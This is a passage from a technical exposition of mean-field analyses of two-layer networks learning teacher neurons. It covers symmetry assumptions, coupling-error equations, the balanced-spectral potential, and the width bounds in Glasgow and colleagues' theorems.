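If the loss goes to zero, at least a twelfth of the neurons must end at a teacher other than the one they started closest to. The final shares are still equal because zero loss requires it, but nothing keeps them equal during training. The teacher at 90 degrees may reach its full share early, and that kind of imbalance can make the local pull vanish there.

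The theorem does not cover this problem because the proof cannot handle shares that change relative to one another. Wide networks may still succeed on it.

### Why the theorem needs transitivity

The proof has to control how position errors spread among neurons that have already arrived. Consider the interaction Hessian with each neuron's position replaced by the teacher nearest to it at the end of the training period. Glasgow and colleagues call this simplified kernel $H_\infty$. The effect of one neuron on another then depends only on their teachers $j$ and $l$, through a matrix $M_{jl}$. An eigenfunction $v$ of $H_\infty$ likewise takes one value $v_j$ per teacher if its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is not zero, and with equal shares

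$$\frac1n\sum_lM_{jl}v_l=\lambda v_j.$$

During training, only some neurons have arrived near a teacher. If a share $q_l$ of all neurons is near teacher $l$, the arrived neurons act on $v$ through $\sum_lq_lM_{jl}v_l$. When every teacher has the same share, $q_l=q/n$, this sum equals $q\lambda v_j$, so $v$ is still an eigenfunction and its eigenvalue is multiplied by $q$. Glasgow and colleagues call this property consistent restricted isometry. It lets them use the same eigenfunctions throughout training in the potential function that measures the total error.

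The eigenfunctions change when the teachers have unequal shares of the neurons. Suppose there are two teachers 60 degrees apart and $\sigma=h_4$, counting a teacher and its opposite as one. For displacements orthogonal to both teachers, $M_{jl}=4(w_j^*\cdot w_l^*)^3$, which is 4 for a teacher with itself and 1/2 between the two. With equal shares, the eigenfunctions take the values $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ on the two groups of neurons. If 40% of all neurons have reached the first teacher and 10% the second, the values become approximately $(1,0.17)$ and $(-0.04,1)$. A potential function built from the equal-share eigenfunctions would then no longer match the interaction.

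The condition on the inputs splits $H_\infty$ into two uncoupled parts, one acting within $V$ and the other orthogonally to it. The orthogonal part is the same in every direction, so its complexity depends on the teachers and not on the input dimension. This step does not need transitivity. Even without it, Glasgow and colleagues obtain suitably bounded eigenfunctions for any distribution of neurons over the teachers, although the bound worsens as the smallest share of neurons shrinks. A suitable set of eigenfunctions therefore exists at each moment, but without symmetry the same set may not work at the next moment. They expect that the potential function would then have to depend on time.

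The nearest-teacher property plays a smaller part in the proof. The proof replaces a neuron's current position with its final teacher, which is accurate only if a neuron that has come close to a teacher stays with it. The paper's lemma proves this for arrangements with the required reflection symmetries. For an arrangement without them, like the snub cube, the proof would need another argument, perhaps one based on the local pull.

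Glasgow and Bruna later proved a theorem without assuming symmetry, which supports the view that the assumption is needed for the 2025 paper's particular proof. But their theorem does not cover atomic limits that form from an atomless start, the case for which the 2025 paper introduced the assumption, so it does not show that the assumption can be dropped there.

### Which examples satisfy everything

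Glasgow and colleagues verify all the assumptions of their main theorem only for a single teacher, with the restrictions on activation and dimension described earlier. The two-teacher, orthogonal and ring examples satisfy the symmetry condition, but nobody has shown that they also satisfy local strong convexity and the stability condition, which limits how errors spread between neurons. According to Glasgow and colleagues, gradient training on many of these simple symmetric problems is still not understood.

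None of these three examples is among the problems they simulated. For those, a table in the paper's appendix records which assumptions they believe to hold:

| Problem | Symmetry | Local strong convexity | Stability on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, $\mathrm{He}_4$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teachers spread over a circle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Six random teachers | No | Yes | Probably |
| Staircase function | No | Yes | No |
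| Four-bit parity | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Target function differs from activation | No | No | Yes |

Only the single-teacher problem has a "yes" in every column. The circle is symmetric because rotations can carry any of its points to any other. But for every neuron, there are infinitely many pairs of teachers in which both teachers are equally far from it, so the second part of the assumption fails if read literally, even though almost every neuron has a unique nearest teacher.

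### Close teachers and the correlation loss

Many analyses simplify training by keeping the attraction towards the teachers and dropping the repulsion between neurons. This is equivalent to minimising the correlation loss, which maximises the correlation between each neuron's output and the labels. The correlation loss has the same symmetries as the squared loss, but minimising it can make the neurons of two teachers converge to a single point.

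Take $\sigma=h_4$ and two teachers of mass 1/2 at an angle $\varphi$, and let $\theta$ be a neuron's angle from their bisector in the teachers' plane. Attraction alone gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sin2\theta\,\big(\cos\varphi+\cos2\varphi\cos2\theta\big).$$

If $\varphi$ is below 60 degrees, the expression in brackets is positive for every $\theta$. All neurons in the plane then move to the bisector or its opposite, except those exactly at right angles to it. This happens because the attractions of the two teachers overlap so much that their sum has a single peak between them. Above 60 degrees there are two peaks, but until 90 degrees they are closer together than the teachers are. For example, when the teachers are 75 degrees apart, each is 37.5 degrees from the bisector, but neurons stop about 36.3 degrees from it.

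Now restore the repulsion and suppose that all the neurons are at the bisector. A single neuron displaced from the others moves according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sin2\theta\,\big[(1-\cos\varphi)+(1-\cos2\varphi)\cos2\theta\big],$$

which takes it away from the bisector for every $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees if $\theta$ is small. The neurons at the bisector already cover what the two teachers have in common, and the remaining error rewards neurons that move outwards. The merged state is therefore a saddle of the squared loss. Close teachers are slow to separate, because the rate of escape is about $5\varphi^2$ for small angles in radians. At 30 degrees it is 1.27, and at 10 degrees only 0.15.

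Merging also adds little loss. At 30 degrees, the merged network has a loss of about 0.04, compared with 0.78 for a network that outputs zero. Someone who stopped training early could easily mistake two such teachers for one.

Merging under the correlation loss is much more common for ReLU neurons. Li and colleagues consider any number of unit-length teachers with the same angle, at most 90 degrees, between every pair. For any number of unit-length students, the correlation loss has a unique global minimum, where every student points in the teachers' average direction. With two teachers, this holds up to an angle of about 127.5 degrees. So students merge even when the ReLU teachers are orthogonal, unlike with orthogonal $h_4$ teachers.

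Both objectives are symmetric, so symmetry cannot explain why the squared loss separates the teachers. Neurons cannot cross the hyperplane halfway between the teachers under either objective. Under the correlation loss, they approach this hyperplane from both sides and stay there, but under the squared loss, repulsion can push them apart again. The merged state is therefore unstable under the squared loss, but this does not prove that a population that starts uniform ends at the teachers.

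### Symmetry and the dimension of the problem

The flow inherits symmetries under much weaker conditions than the theorem requires. In *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, Hajjar and Chizat (2023) study infinitely wide networks with trainable output weights. They show that if a rotation or reflection preserves the target function, the input distribution and the initial distribution of neurons, it also preserves the neuron distribution and the network's output at all later times. Their result doesn't require the target to come from teachers or the symmetries to act transitively on any set.

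The symmetry assumptions are used here mainly to reduce the dimension. Suppose the target depends only on the projection of the input onto a subspace $H$. Rotating the directions orthogonal to $H$ then changes nothing, so a neuron's exact direction in that complement is irrelevant. For ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the population of neurons follows a closed equation in two quantities, a neuron's angle to $H$ and the direction of its projection onto $H$. The alignment equation for a single teacher is the same kind of reduction, where $H$ is a line.

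If the target is the length of the projection, $f^*(x)=\|x_H\|$, rotations within $H$ are also symmetries, and the dynamics reduce to an equation in one variable, a neuron's angle to $H$. Hajjar and Chizat simulated this equation with $d=30$ and a five-dimensional $H$. Neurons with positive output weights gathered at angle zero, while those with negative output weights moved towards 90 degrees. Hajjar and Chizat could not prove that the neurons converge to $H$ and left this as an open problem.

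Their example also shows that a reduction can make a limit look more concentrated than it is. The expected limit in the reduced equation is a single atom at angle zero, but in the original space, rotations within $H$ spread those neurons evenly over the unit sphere of $H$. The atom corresponds to a finite set of neurons only if $H$ is a line.

Symmetry can also limit what the network computes. If the target is odd, so that $f^*(-x)=-f^*(x)$, and the output weights start symmetrically around zero, the network's output stays odd. An odd output from a ReLU network without biases is linear, because $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$. Hajjar and Chizat prove that such a network converges exponentially fast to the best linear approximation of the target. For $x_1x_2x_3$ the best linear approximation is zero, so no neuron moves. A different initialization could not achieve a lower error, because Hajjar and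 Chizat show that discarding the even part of any network's output never raises its error on an odd target. No ReLU network without biases can therefore fit an odd target better than the best linear function does.

### Sets that neurons cannot leave

*Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of symmetry in a distribution of neurons. A distribution is weakly invariant if every map in the group leaves it unchanged as a whole. It is strongly invariant if every map leaves each individual neuron unchanged, which means that all the neurons lie in the set of positions fixed by the whole group. The uniform distribution on the sphere is weakly invariant under all rotations, although rotations move almost every neuron.

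Requiring weak invariance does not raise the lowest achievable loss on a symmetric problem. Averaging a distribution over all its rotated and reflected copies makes it weakly invariant, and because the loss is convex in the distribution, this averaging cannot increase the loss. Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove that the flow preserves weak invariance for a general class of networks whose units can have several layers. They also compare ordinary training, data augmentation (training on randomly transformed examples), and feature averaging (averaging the network's output over all transformations). If the data are symmetric and the initial distribution is weakly invariant, all three follow the same infinite-width flow.

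The flow also preserves strong invariance, which can exclude the best solution. If $gw=w$, then $g\,\xi_t(w)=\xi_t(gw)=\xi_t(w)$, so a neuron that starts at a fixed point of $g$ stays among the fixed points of $g$. Maass Martínez and Fontbona construct a problem in which every strongly invariant distribution has a higher loss than the global minimum.

The single-teacher example with $\sigma=h_4$ is a simpler case. The reflection that swaps $w^*$ and $-w^*$ fixes exactly the points of the equator, so neurons that start there cannot leave. When neurons are initialized uniformly, the last to converge are those that start close to the equator.

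Maass Martínez and Fontbona tested how well strong invariance persists in finite networks of 5 to 5,000 units. Their teacher had five units, and the symmetry swapped the two coordinates of both input and output. They started all the students' units at positions that the symmetry leaves unchanged, then trained them with stochastic gradient descent without constraining them to stay there. When the teacher was symmetric, narrow networks drifted away from this set of positions, but wide ones stayed close to it. Wide networks also left the set when the teacher was not symmetric.

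They describe this persistence as a phenomenon of large networks. The formula above holds at any width if training uses exact gradients, which suggests a more specific cause. Noise from random examples breaks the symmetry at each step, and the smaller steps used for wide networks average that noise out.

Continuous symmetries restrict atomic limits even when no neuron starts in a trap. Suppose that the limit has an atom of mass $p$ and that a continuous family of rotations preserves the problem. Each rotated copy of the atom must also have mass $p$. If the rotations moved the atom, there would be infinitely many copies, and their total mass would exceed one. So every atom must sit at a point that all these rotations fix. With a single teacher, an atom can sit at the teacher, because the rotations that preserve the problem turn the sphere around the teacher's axis. With three equally spaced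 teachers and $h_4$, or two orthogonal teachers and $h_2$, no atom can sit at a teacher, because the rotations that preserve the problem move the teachers.

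## How closely a network of finite width follows the limit

A finite-width network departs from the mean-field flow because it starts from $m$ sampled positions. The more training magnifies this small discrepancy, the wider the network must be to stay close to the flow. If the neurons of a wide network continue to behave like independent draws from $\rho_t$, this is called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

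### Pairing each real neuron with an ideal one

Draw the starting positions $w_1,\dots,w_m$ independently from $\rho_0$. Real neuron $i$ has position $\hat\xi_t(w_i)$ at time $t$, and its velocity depends on the other real neurons and on the $n$ training examples. Give it an ideal partner that starts at the same $w_i$ but follows the mean-field flow, as if the network were infinitely wide and the data unlimited. The coupling error is the difference between the two:

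$$\Delta_t(i)=\hat\xi_t(w_i)-\xi_t(w_i),\qquad \Delta_0(i)=0.$$

The ideal neurons do not interact, so at every time they are $m$ independent draws from $\rho_t$. Their average output differs from that of the infinite network only by sampling error. With $\sigma=h_4$ and a uniform start, for example, the mean squared difference is almost exactly $1/m$ at initialization. The rest of the discrepancy comes from the coupling error, and Glasgow and colleagues combine the two in one inequality, which holds with high probability:

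$$\mathbb{E}_x\big(f_{\hat\rho_t}(x)-f_{\rho_t}(x)\big)^2\le 2C_{\rm reg}^2\Big(\frac1m\sum_i\|\Delta_t(i)\|\Big)^2+\frac{\log m}{m}.$$

Controlling the average coupling error is therefore enough to control the error in the network's output, but it is stricter than necessary. If two real neurons swapped positions, both would have large coupling errors, but the network would compute the same function.

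### The error equation

To find how $\Delta_t(i)$ changes, start from the velocity of the ideal neuron and turn it into that of the real one step by step. Replacing the infinite population by the $m$ ideal neurons changes the velocity by about $1/\sqrt m$. Moving those neurons to their real positions gives an interaction term, and moving neuron $i$ itself gives a local term. Finally, replacing averages over all possible data by averages over $n$ examples adds about $1/\sqrt n$. The result is

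$$\frac{d}{dt}\Delta_t(i)=D_t(w_i)\,\Delta_t(i)-\frac1m\sum_jH_t(w_i,w_j)\,\Delta_t(j)+\varepsilon_t(i).$$

The local Hessian $D_t$ magnifies an error wherever the potential curves downwards and shrinks it wherever the potential curves upwards.

The interaction Hessian $H_t(w,w')$ is the mixed second derivative of the kernel at the two neurons' current positions, projected onto the sphere. To see why it damps errors, sum its effect over all pairs:

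$$\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\Delta_t(i)^\top H_t(w_i,w_j)\Delta_t(j)\approx\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Big(\frac1m\sum_i\sigma'(\xi_t(w_i)\cdot x)\,x\cdot\Delta_t(i)\Big)^2\Big].$$

To first order, the expression inside the square is the change in the network's output caused by the errors. The interaction therefore resists errors that change the output but does not affect combinations of errors whose effects cancel.

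The source $\varepsilon_t(i)$ contains the sampling errors and everything of second order:

$$\|\varepsilon_t(i)\|\le2\varepsilon_m+\varepsilon_n+2C_{\rm reg}\Big(\|\Delta_t(i)\|^2+\frac1m\sum_j\|\Delta_t(j)\|^2\Big),$$

$$\varepsilon_m=\frac{d^{3/2}\log(mT)}{\sqrt m},\qquad \varepsilon_n=\frac{\sqrt d\,\log^2n}{\sqrt n}.$$

The starting positions are drawn only once, so the sampling part does not average out over time. Glasgow and Bruna later made this precise for flows that converge fast enough. They split the source into two parts. The first has size about $1/\sqrt m$ and settles to a constant push on each neuron. The second, with unlimited data, is of order $1/m$ as long as the coupling errors are still of order $1/\sqrt m$.

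### Why the standard bound is useless over long times

The usual way to bound such an equation ignores the signs of its terms. If $D_t$ and $H_t$ never exceed $\Lambda$ in norm and the source never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the largest coupling error grows at a rate of at most $2\Lambda$ times itself plus $\varepsilon$. Grönwall's inequality then gives

$$\max_i\|\Delta_t(i)\|\le\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{2\Lambda t}-1}{2\Lambda}.$$

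Since $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, keeping this bound small requires a width of order $e^{4\Lambda t}$. This is acceptable when the training time is fixed, and also when it is of order $\log d$, because the exponential is then a power of $d$. Mahankali and co-authors obtained a polynomial width for their quartic problem this way, using a more careful coefficient that changes over time.

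With information exponent $k^*\ge4$, training time grows as a power of $d$, and the bound becomes too large to be useful. For $\sigma=h_4$ in 10,000 dimensions, training takes about 66,000 units of time to reach an error of 0.2 under the earlier heuristic, so even with $2\Lambda=1$ the bound contains a factor of $e^{66{,}000}$.

The bound is weak because it assumes that every neuron is always at the most unstable position and always receives the largest error in the network. In Glasgow and colleagues' simulation of $\mathrm{He}_4$ in 32 dimensions, both the local Hessian and the coupling error differ greatly between neurons at any one time. Most earlier results that avoid the exponential for noiseless training let the width go to infinity first, so we cannot use them to determine how wide a network needs to be. Glasgow and colleagues know of one exception, for a specific bottleneck architecture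 and a symmetric target.

### Error growth tied to alignment

Without the interaction, an error that arises at time $s$ grows up to time $t$ according to the local stability matrix $J_{t,s}(w)$, which obeys the same equation as the derivative $J_t$ of the flow map but starts at time $s$. At first sight, $J_{t,s}$ should grow exponentially for as long as a neuron stays in a non-convex region, which is a very long time for a neuron near the equator.

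What prevents this is that the region near the equator is flat as well as non-convex. With one teacher and $\sigma=h_k$, a neuron's alignment grows at a speed $V(\alpha)$ proportional to $\alpha^{k-1}$ while $\alpha$ is small. Differentiating gives

$$V'(\alpha)=(k-1)\,\frac{V(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

The left side is the rate at which an error in alignment grows. The ratio $V/\alpha$ on the right is the relative rate at which the alignment itself grows. Glasgow and colleagues call this property self-concordance: the local Hessian is at most a constant times the velocity divided by the alignment. A slow neuron therefore magnifies its errors slowly too. On a logarithmic scale, the error grows at most $k-1$ times as fast as the alignment, so

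$$\|J_{t,s}(w)\|\lesssim\Big(\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_s}\Big)^{k-1}.$$

A typical neuron starts with alignment $1/\sqrt d$ and cannot exceed 1. Its errors therefore grow by a factor of at most about $\sqrt d^{\,k-1}$ during training, however long training lasts. For $d=32$ and $k=4$, this factor is 181.

The alignment equation gives a sharper value. All neurons with the same alignment move at the same speed on the common clock, so an error in the direction of the teacher grows by the ratio of the neuron's current angular speed to its initial one:

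$$\frac{\alpha_t^{k-1}\sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}}{\alpha_0^{k-1}\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2}}.$$

For $k=4$, this ratio is largest when a neuron is 30 degrees from the teacher, where the local Hessian changes sign. In 32 dimensions, the ratio's maximum value for a typical neuron is about 60. Once the neuron is within 30 degrees, the contraction onto the teacher shrinks the error again.

Stragglers start with much smaller alignments, so the same formula gives them larger factors. But a straggler cannot use up its whole factor quickly. A neuron with alignment $\alpha_s$ needs a time of order $\alpha_s^{-(k-2)}$ just to double it. So by time $t$, either the alignment has at most doubled, and the error has grown by at most about $2^{k-1}$, or $1/\alpha_s$ is at most of order $(t-s)^{1/(k-2)}$. In both cases

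$$\|J_{t,s}(w)\|=O\big(1+(t-s)^{(k-1)/(k-2)}\big),$$

which is $t^{3/2}$ for $k=4$. In the 10,000-dimensional example, the neurons that leave the equator when the error reaches 0.2 have magnified their initial errors by about 20 million. That is a large number, but it is negligible next to $e^{66{,}000}$.

Glasgow and colleagues assume a bound of this kind in their main theorem. They define $J_{\max}$ as the larger of two quantities: the supremum of $\|J_{t,s}(w)\|$ over all neurons and times up to $T$, and the supremum over times of its mean square over the initial distribution. They require $J_{\max}$ to be at most polynomial in $d$ and $T$.

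### How neurons could pass errors to one another

Once the interaction term is restored, errors can compound across neurons, so bounding each neuron's own growth is not enough. Suppose that one neuron leaves the equator early and magnifies its error 181 times. Through the interaction term, it displaces a second neuron that is still near the equator. When the second neuron leaves, it magnifies this error by another factor of 181 and passes the result to a third. If five neurons did this in turn, each passing on its whole error, the total growth would be about $2\times10^{11}$. With enough neurons in the chain, the error would grow exponentially even though no single neuron magnified it by more than a polynomial factor.

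The interaction damps errors overall, but damping does not exclude such a chain. Glasgow and colleagues point out that errors could also oscillate between neurons with growing amplitude. They therefore assume a limit on how much error a neuron can pass on. Recall that $B_\tau$ is the set of points within distance $\tau$ of a teacher. The average stability parameter is

$$J_{\rm avg}(\tau)=\sup_{s\le t\le T,\;w',\,v}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho_0}\Big[\big\|J_{t,s}(w)\,H_s(w,w')\,v\big\|\,\mathbf 1\big(\xi_t(w)\notin B_\tau\big)\Big],$$

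where $v$ ranges over unit vectors. In words, displace one neuron $w'$ at time $s$ by a unit distance in the direction $v$. This displacement exerts a force $H_s(w,w')v$ on every other neuron, and $J_{t,s}(w)$ magnifies the effect until time $t$. $J_{\rm avg}$ is the average effect, counting only neurons that have not reached a teacher by time $t$.

The assumption is that $J_{\rm avg}(\tau)$ is at most $1/T$ times a power of $1/\tau$. The scale $1/T$ is natural because the displaced neuron keeps exerting its force throughout training. With this scale, the error it passes on over time $T$ adds up to a constant multiple of its own error, where the constant does not grow with the dimension.

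For a single teacher, the assumption holds because the force between neurons is weak near the equator, which offsets the growth that follows. The force depends on the neurons' inner product raised to the power $k-1$, so its average over all neurons with alignment $\alpha_s$ is at most of order $\max(1/\sqrt d,\alpha_s)^{k-1}$. The growth after that is at most $(\alpha_t/\alpha_s)^{k-1}$. For a neuron that starts with at least typical alignment, the product of these bounds is of order $\alpha_t^{k-1}$. For neurons that start with less, the bound in terms of time gives the same order, provided $t$ is at most of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$.

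The last step is to average $\alpha_t^{k-1}$ over the neurons that have not yet arrived. Neurons still near the equator contribute only about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, which is below $1/T$. Neurons in transit contribute a constant each, but their escape times vary so widely that only a fraction of about $1/T$ is in transit at any moment. This variation keeps errors from spreading, though it also makes training slow.

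### Two measures of error that fail

The averaging argument fails near the teachers. Two neurons at the same teacher interact strongly, so displacing one has an effect of constant size on the other. The proof therefore has to use the damping effect of $H_t$ in this region. To do so, it needs a single number that summarises all the coupling errors and that the interaction cannot increase.

Take one teacher, with all the neurons already close to it. Up to a constant factor that only changes the time scale, the interaction then moves every neuron by minus the average error:

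$$\frac{d}{dt}\Delta_t(i)=-\frac1m\sum_j\Delta_t(j).$$

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the neurons is displaced by the same unit vector $u$ and the others have no error. The average error is then $pu$. The interaction moves the displaced neurons back towards their correct positions at speed $p$, but it also pushes the others away from theirs at the same speed.

The mean absolute error therefore changes at the rate

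$$-p\cdot p+(1-p)\cdot p=p(1-2p),$$

which is positive whenever fewer than half the neurons are displaced. (Glasgow and colleagues print the rate as $1-2p$, without the factor $p$, but its sign is the same.) If the process runs to its end, the average error vanishes, the displaced neurons are left with an error of $1-p$ and the others with an error of $p$. The mean absolute error has risen from $p$ to $2p(1-p)$. With $p=0.1$ it rises from 0.10 to 0.18. An increase like this could occur again and again during training, so the mean absolute error alone cannot serve as the potential.

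The mean squared error passes this test, since it falls from $p$ to $p(1-p)$ in the same example, but it still fails because it gives too much weight to errors concentrated in a few neurons. Errors of size 1 in a fraction $p$ of neurons contribute $p$ to the mean absolute error but $\sqrt p$ to the root-mean-square error, which is ten times as much if $p=0.01$. The stability assumption controls only averages, so the errors passed on at some moment could all fall on the roughly $1/T$ of neurons then in transit. Their root-mean-square would then be about $\sqrt T$ times their mean absolute value. The bound on what is passed on would weaken from $1/T$ to about $1/\sqrt T$, and the total over training would no longer be bounded.

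### The combined potential

The solution is to add a second term to the mean absolute error that falls at least as fast as the first can rise. In the one-teacher example, the length of the average error does this:

$$\Phi=\frac1m\sum_i\|\Delta(i)\|+\Big\|\frac1m\sum_i\Delta(i)\Big\|.$$

The interaction moves each neuron at a speed equal to the length of the average error, so it raises the first term at most at that rate. It lowers the second term at exactly that rate. In the example with a fraction $p$ displaced, $\Phi$ falls from $2p$ to $2p(1-p)$. (With an even activation, the errors of neurons near $-w^*$ enter the average with the opposite sign.)

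With several teachers, the interaction damps different patterns of error at different rates, so the second term needs one part for each rate. The patterns are eigenfunctions of $H_\infty$, the simplified interaction Hessian in which each neuron sits at its final teacher. An eigenfunction $v$ assigns a vector $v(w)$ to every neuron. For each eigenvalue $\lambda$, let $\mathcal B_\lambda$ be an orthonormal basis of its eigenfunctions, and define

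$$S_\lambda=\Big(\sum_{v\in\mathcal B_\lambda}\Big(\frac1m\sum_iv(w_i)\cdot\Delta(i)\Big)^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \Phi=\frac1m\sum_i\|\Delta(i)\|+\sum_\lambda\eta_\lambda S_\lambda.$$

The weights $\eta_\lambda$ have to satisfy

$$\sum_{v\in\mathcal B_\lambda}v(w)v(w)^\top\preceq\eta_\lambda^2I\ \text{ for every }w,\qquad \sum_\lambda\eta_\lambda^2\le C_b.$$

Glasgow and colleagues call this a balanced spectral decomposition. The balance condition means that no eigenfunction concentrates on a small group of neurons, and it serves two purposes in the proof.

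The second term of $\Phi$ offsets growth in the first, the mean absolute error. If all neurons have arrived, the interaction reduces $S_\lambda$ at the rate $\lambda S_\lambda$, so the second term falls at the rate $\sum_\lambda\eta_\lambda\lambda S_\lambda$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the balance condition, each neuron's speed is at most this sum, so the mean absolute error cannot rise faster than the second term falls. If only a share of the neurons has arrived, both rates are multiplied by that share. This step needs the restricted isometry that the symmetry assumption provides.

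Balance also prevents the problem that ruled out the mean squared error, because a disturbance of average size $g$ across the neurons changes $\Phi$ by at most $(1+C_b)g$, no matter which neurons it affects.

The number $C_b$ is finite because there are finitely many teachers. Each eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue takes one value per teacher, so $N$ teachers in $d$ dimensions allow at most $Nd$ independent such eigenfunctions. The factor $d$ would make the width depend on the dimension through $C_b$ in an uncontrolled way. It disappears because the directions orthogonal to all the teachers share their eigenvalues, and $S_\lambda$ measures the error in all these directions together as the length of one vector.

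Glasgow and colleagues bound $C_b$ by twice the number of teachers or a power of the dimension of the teachers' span, whichever is smaller. Their derivation undercounts the eigenfunctions within the span. For $n$ orthogonal teachers and $h_4$, there are $n(n-1)$ such eigenfunctions, which exceeds the $n$ they allow when $n\ge3$. The correct count is still independent of $d$, so the argument still holds. If the teachers filled a curve, $H_\infty$ could have infinitely many eigenvalues, and the sum of the $\eta_\lambda^2$ could diverge. Activations of finite degree avoid this because they limit the rank of $H_\infty$ even when the teachers fill a curve.

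### From the potential to a bound on the error

Local strong convexity makes the coupling errors of neurons near a teacher shrink at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{L(\rho_t)}$, which is at least the target accuracy $\delta$ until training reaches it. Neurons further away contribute only what the stability assumption allows. Together, these estimates give an inequality for the potential up to time $T$:

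$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}\le-\frac{C_{\rm LSC}\,\delta}{C}\,\Phi(t)+C\,J_{\rm avg}\int_0^t\Phi(s)\,ds+C\,J_{\max}\,t\,(\varepsilon_m+\varepsilon_n).$$

Here $C_{\rm LSC}$ is the constant in the local strong convexity condition, and the integral collects the errors passed on at all earlier times.

Without the local pull (the first term), and with $J_{\rm avg}=1/T$, the inequality allows $\Phi$ to grow like $\exp(t\sqrt{C/T})$, which reaches $\exp(\sqrt{CT})$ at the end of training. For $T=66{,}000$ and $C=1$, this is about $e^{257}$, far below the Grönwall bound but still too large to be useful. The first term lowers the growth rate from order $1/\sqrt T$ to order $1/(\delta T)$, so over a period of length $T$, $\Phi$ grows by a factor that depends on $\delta$ and the teachers but not on $T$ or $d$.

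The final factor can be exponential in a power of $1/\delta$, because the proof has to choose $\tau$ proportional to $\delta$ and $J_{\rm avg}(\tau)$ may grow as a power of $1/\tau$. "Polynomially many neurons" means polynomial in the dimension and the training time for a fixed accuracy. The theorem does not guarantee that halving the error multiplies the necessary width by a constant.

### Theorem 1

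The theorem assumes smoothness, the two stability bounds, structured local strong convexity and symmetry, all up to time $T$. There is then a constant $C$, depending on the accuracy and the teachers but not on $d$, such that if

$$J_{\max}^4\,T^3\,(\varepsilon_n+\varepsilon_m)\le\frac1C,$$

then with high probability, for all $t\le T$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big(f_{\hat\rho_t}(x)-f_{\rho_t}(x)\big)^2\le\big(C\,J_{\max}\,t\,(\varepsilon_m+\varepsilon_n)\big)^2.$$

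Here $\varepsilon_m$ is $\log(mT)\max(\sqrt d\,J_{\max},d^{3/2})/\sqrt m$, which is larger than before because $J_{\rm avg}$ must also be estimated from $m$ neurons. The condition on $J_{\max}^4T^3$ keeps the second-order terms of the error equation negligible.

The theorem as printed also bounds the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the real network and the mean-field distribution by the same quantity, which cannot be right in high dimension. In 32 dimensions, even a million random neurons leave a typical point of the sphere about 0.7 away from the nearest neuron, so the two distributions are far apart in $W_1$ before training begins. The proof instead bounds the average coupling error, and hence the distance between the real neurons and their ideal partners. The output bound follows from this, except for a sampling term of order $\log m/m$ that the formula omits at very early times.

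### Theorem 2 and practical widths

Theorem 2 applies this result to the single-teacher problem, under the conditions given earlier, up to the time $T(\delta)$ at which the infinite network reaches a loss of $\delta^2$. If

$$n\ge d^{11k^*}\quad\text{and}\quad m\ge d^{13k^*},$$

then with high probability the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs stays below $3\delta^2$ until then. The finite network's own loss at time $T(\delta)$ is therefore at most about $7.5\,\delta^2$. According to Glasgow and colleagues, this was the first guarantee of its kind with polynomial width over a training time that is polynomial in $d$.

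The theorem requires far more neurons and examples than is practical. For $k^*=4$, it requires $d^{52}$ neurons and $d^{44}$ examples. In 32 dimensions, this means about $2\times10^{78}$ neurons and $2\times10^{66}$ examples, though the theorem may not cover so small a dimension. A single neuron needs only about $d^3$ examples at this information exponent. In the simulations, the output error fell in proportion to $1/m$ from the smallest width tested, 4,096 neurons.

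The exponents seem to come from how the proof handles worst cases. The definition of $J_{\max}$ includes the mean square of the growth factor, and for a typical neuron the square is about $d^{k^*-1}$. With this value and $T\approx d^{(k^*-2)/2}$, the condition of Theorem 1 becomes $m\gtrsim d^{13k^*-15}$ and $n\gtrsim d^{11k^*-13}$, up to logarithms. These requirements are large mostly because the proof has to keep the second-order terms small. If the linear error equation were exact, the final bound of Theorem 1 would need a width of only about $d^{5k^*-5}$, or $d^{15}$ instead of $d^{37}$ for $k^*=4$. The theorem is therefore best read as a proof that no exponential obstacle exists, and it gives little information about the width at which a network begins to follow the limit.

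Glasgow and colleagues also derive a statistical advantage over the lazy regime, where a very wide network needs a number of examples that grows like $d$ to a power proportional to the activation's degree. In their setting, the power is proportional to $k^*$. But their guarantee requires $d^{44}$ examples, so it can establish this advantage only for activations of very high degree.

The theorem covers continuous-time gradient flow on a fixed set of examples. It does not treat stochastic gradient descent or finite step sizes.

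### Whether the assumptions are necessary

Neural networks in general are not guaranteed to satisfy the stability and local convexity conditions. Both are conditions on the mean-field flow, so checking them requires solving or analysing that flow. Glasgow and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are probably stronger than necessary, but they consider some more dispensable than others.

They think standard settings require a polynomial bound on $\|J_{t,s}(w)\|$ for most neurons. Without it, some neurons could magnify the sampling error exponentially, and ruling that out would require very precise knowledge of the error's direction. The theorem assumes a bound on $J_{\max}$, which is slightly stronger than a bound for most neurons.

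They are much less sure about the assumption on $J_{\rm avg}$, and they call the need for it "mysterious". They see no other way to rule out errors passing along a chain of neurons, but they found no example of this. In their simulations, the staircase function violates the assumption, yet the finite networks trained on it still followed the wider network.

Local strong convexity is essential to this proof because without it the bound contains the factor $\exp(\sqrt{CT})$, but it may not be necessary in other proofs. Glasgow and Bruna assume nothing about the landscape near the optimum and instead assume that the loss falls quickly. Glasgow and colleagues do not expect the finite rank of $H_\infty$ to be critical, although they found no simple way to control the mean absolute error without it.

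Even some easy problems violate the stability conditions. With $k^*=2$, nearly all neurons are in transit at the same time, so $J_{\rm avg}$ reaches order 1. Over a training time polynomial in $d$, the condition on $J_{\max}$ fails too, because a tiny fraction of neurons starts exponentially close to the equator and magnifies errors exponentially while it stays there. Glasgow and colleagues think that both obstacles are technical. One could let the bound on $J_{\rm avg}$ depend on the two times $s$ and $t$, and exclude the worst neurons from $J_{\max}$, which are a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$ up to polynomial factors.

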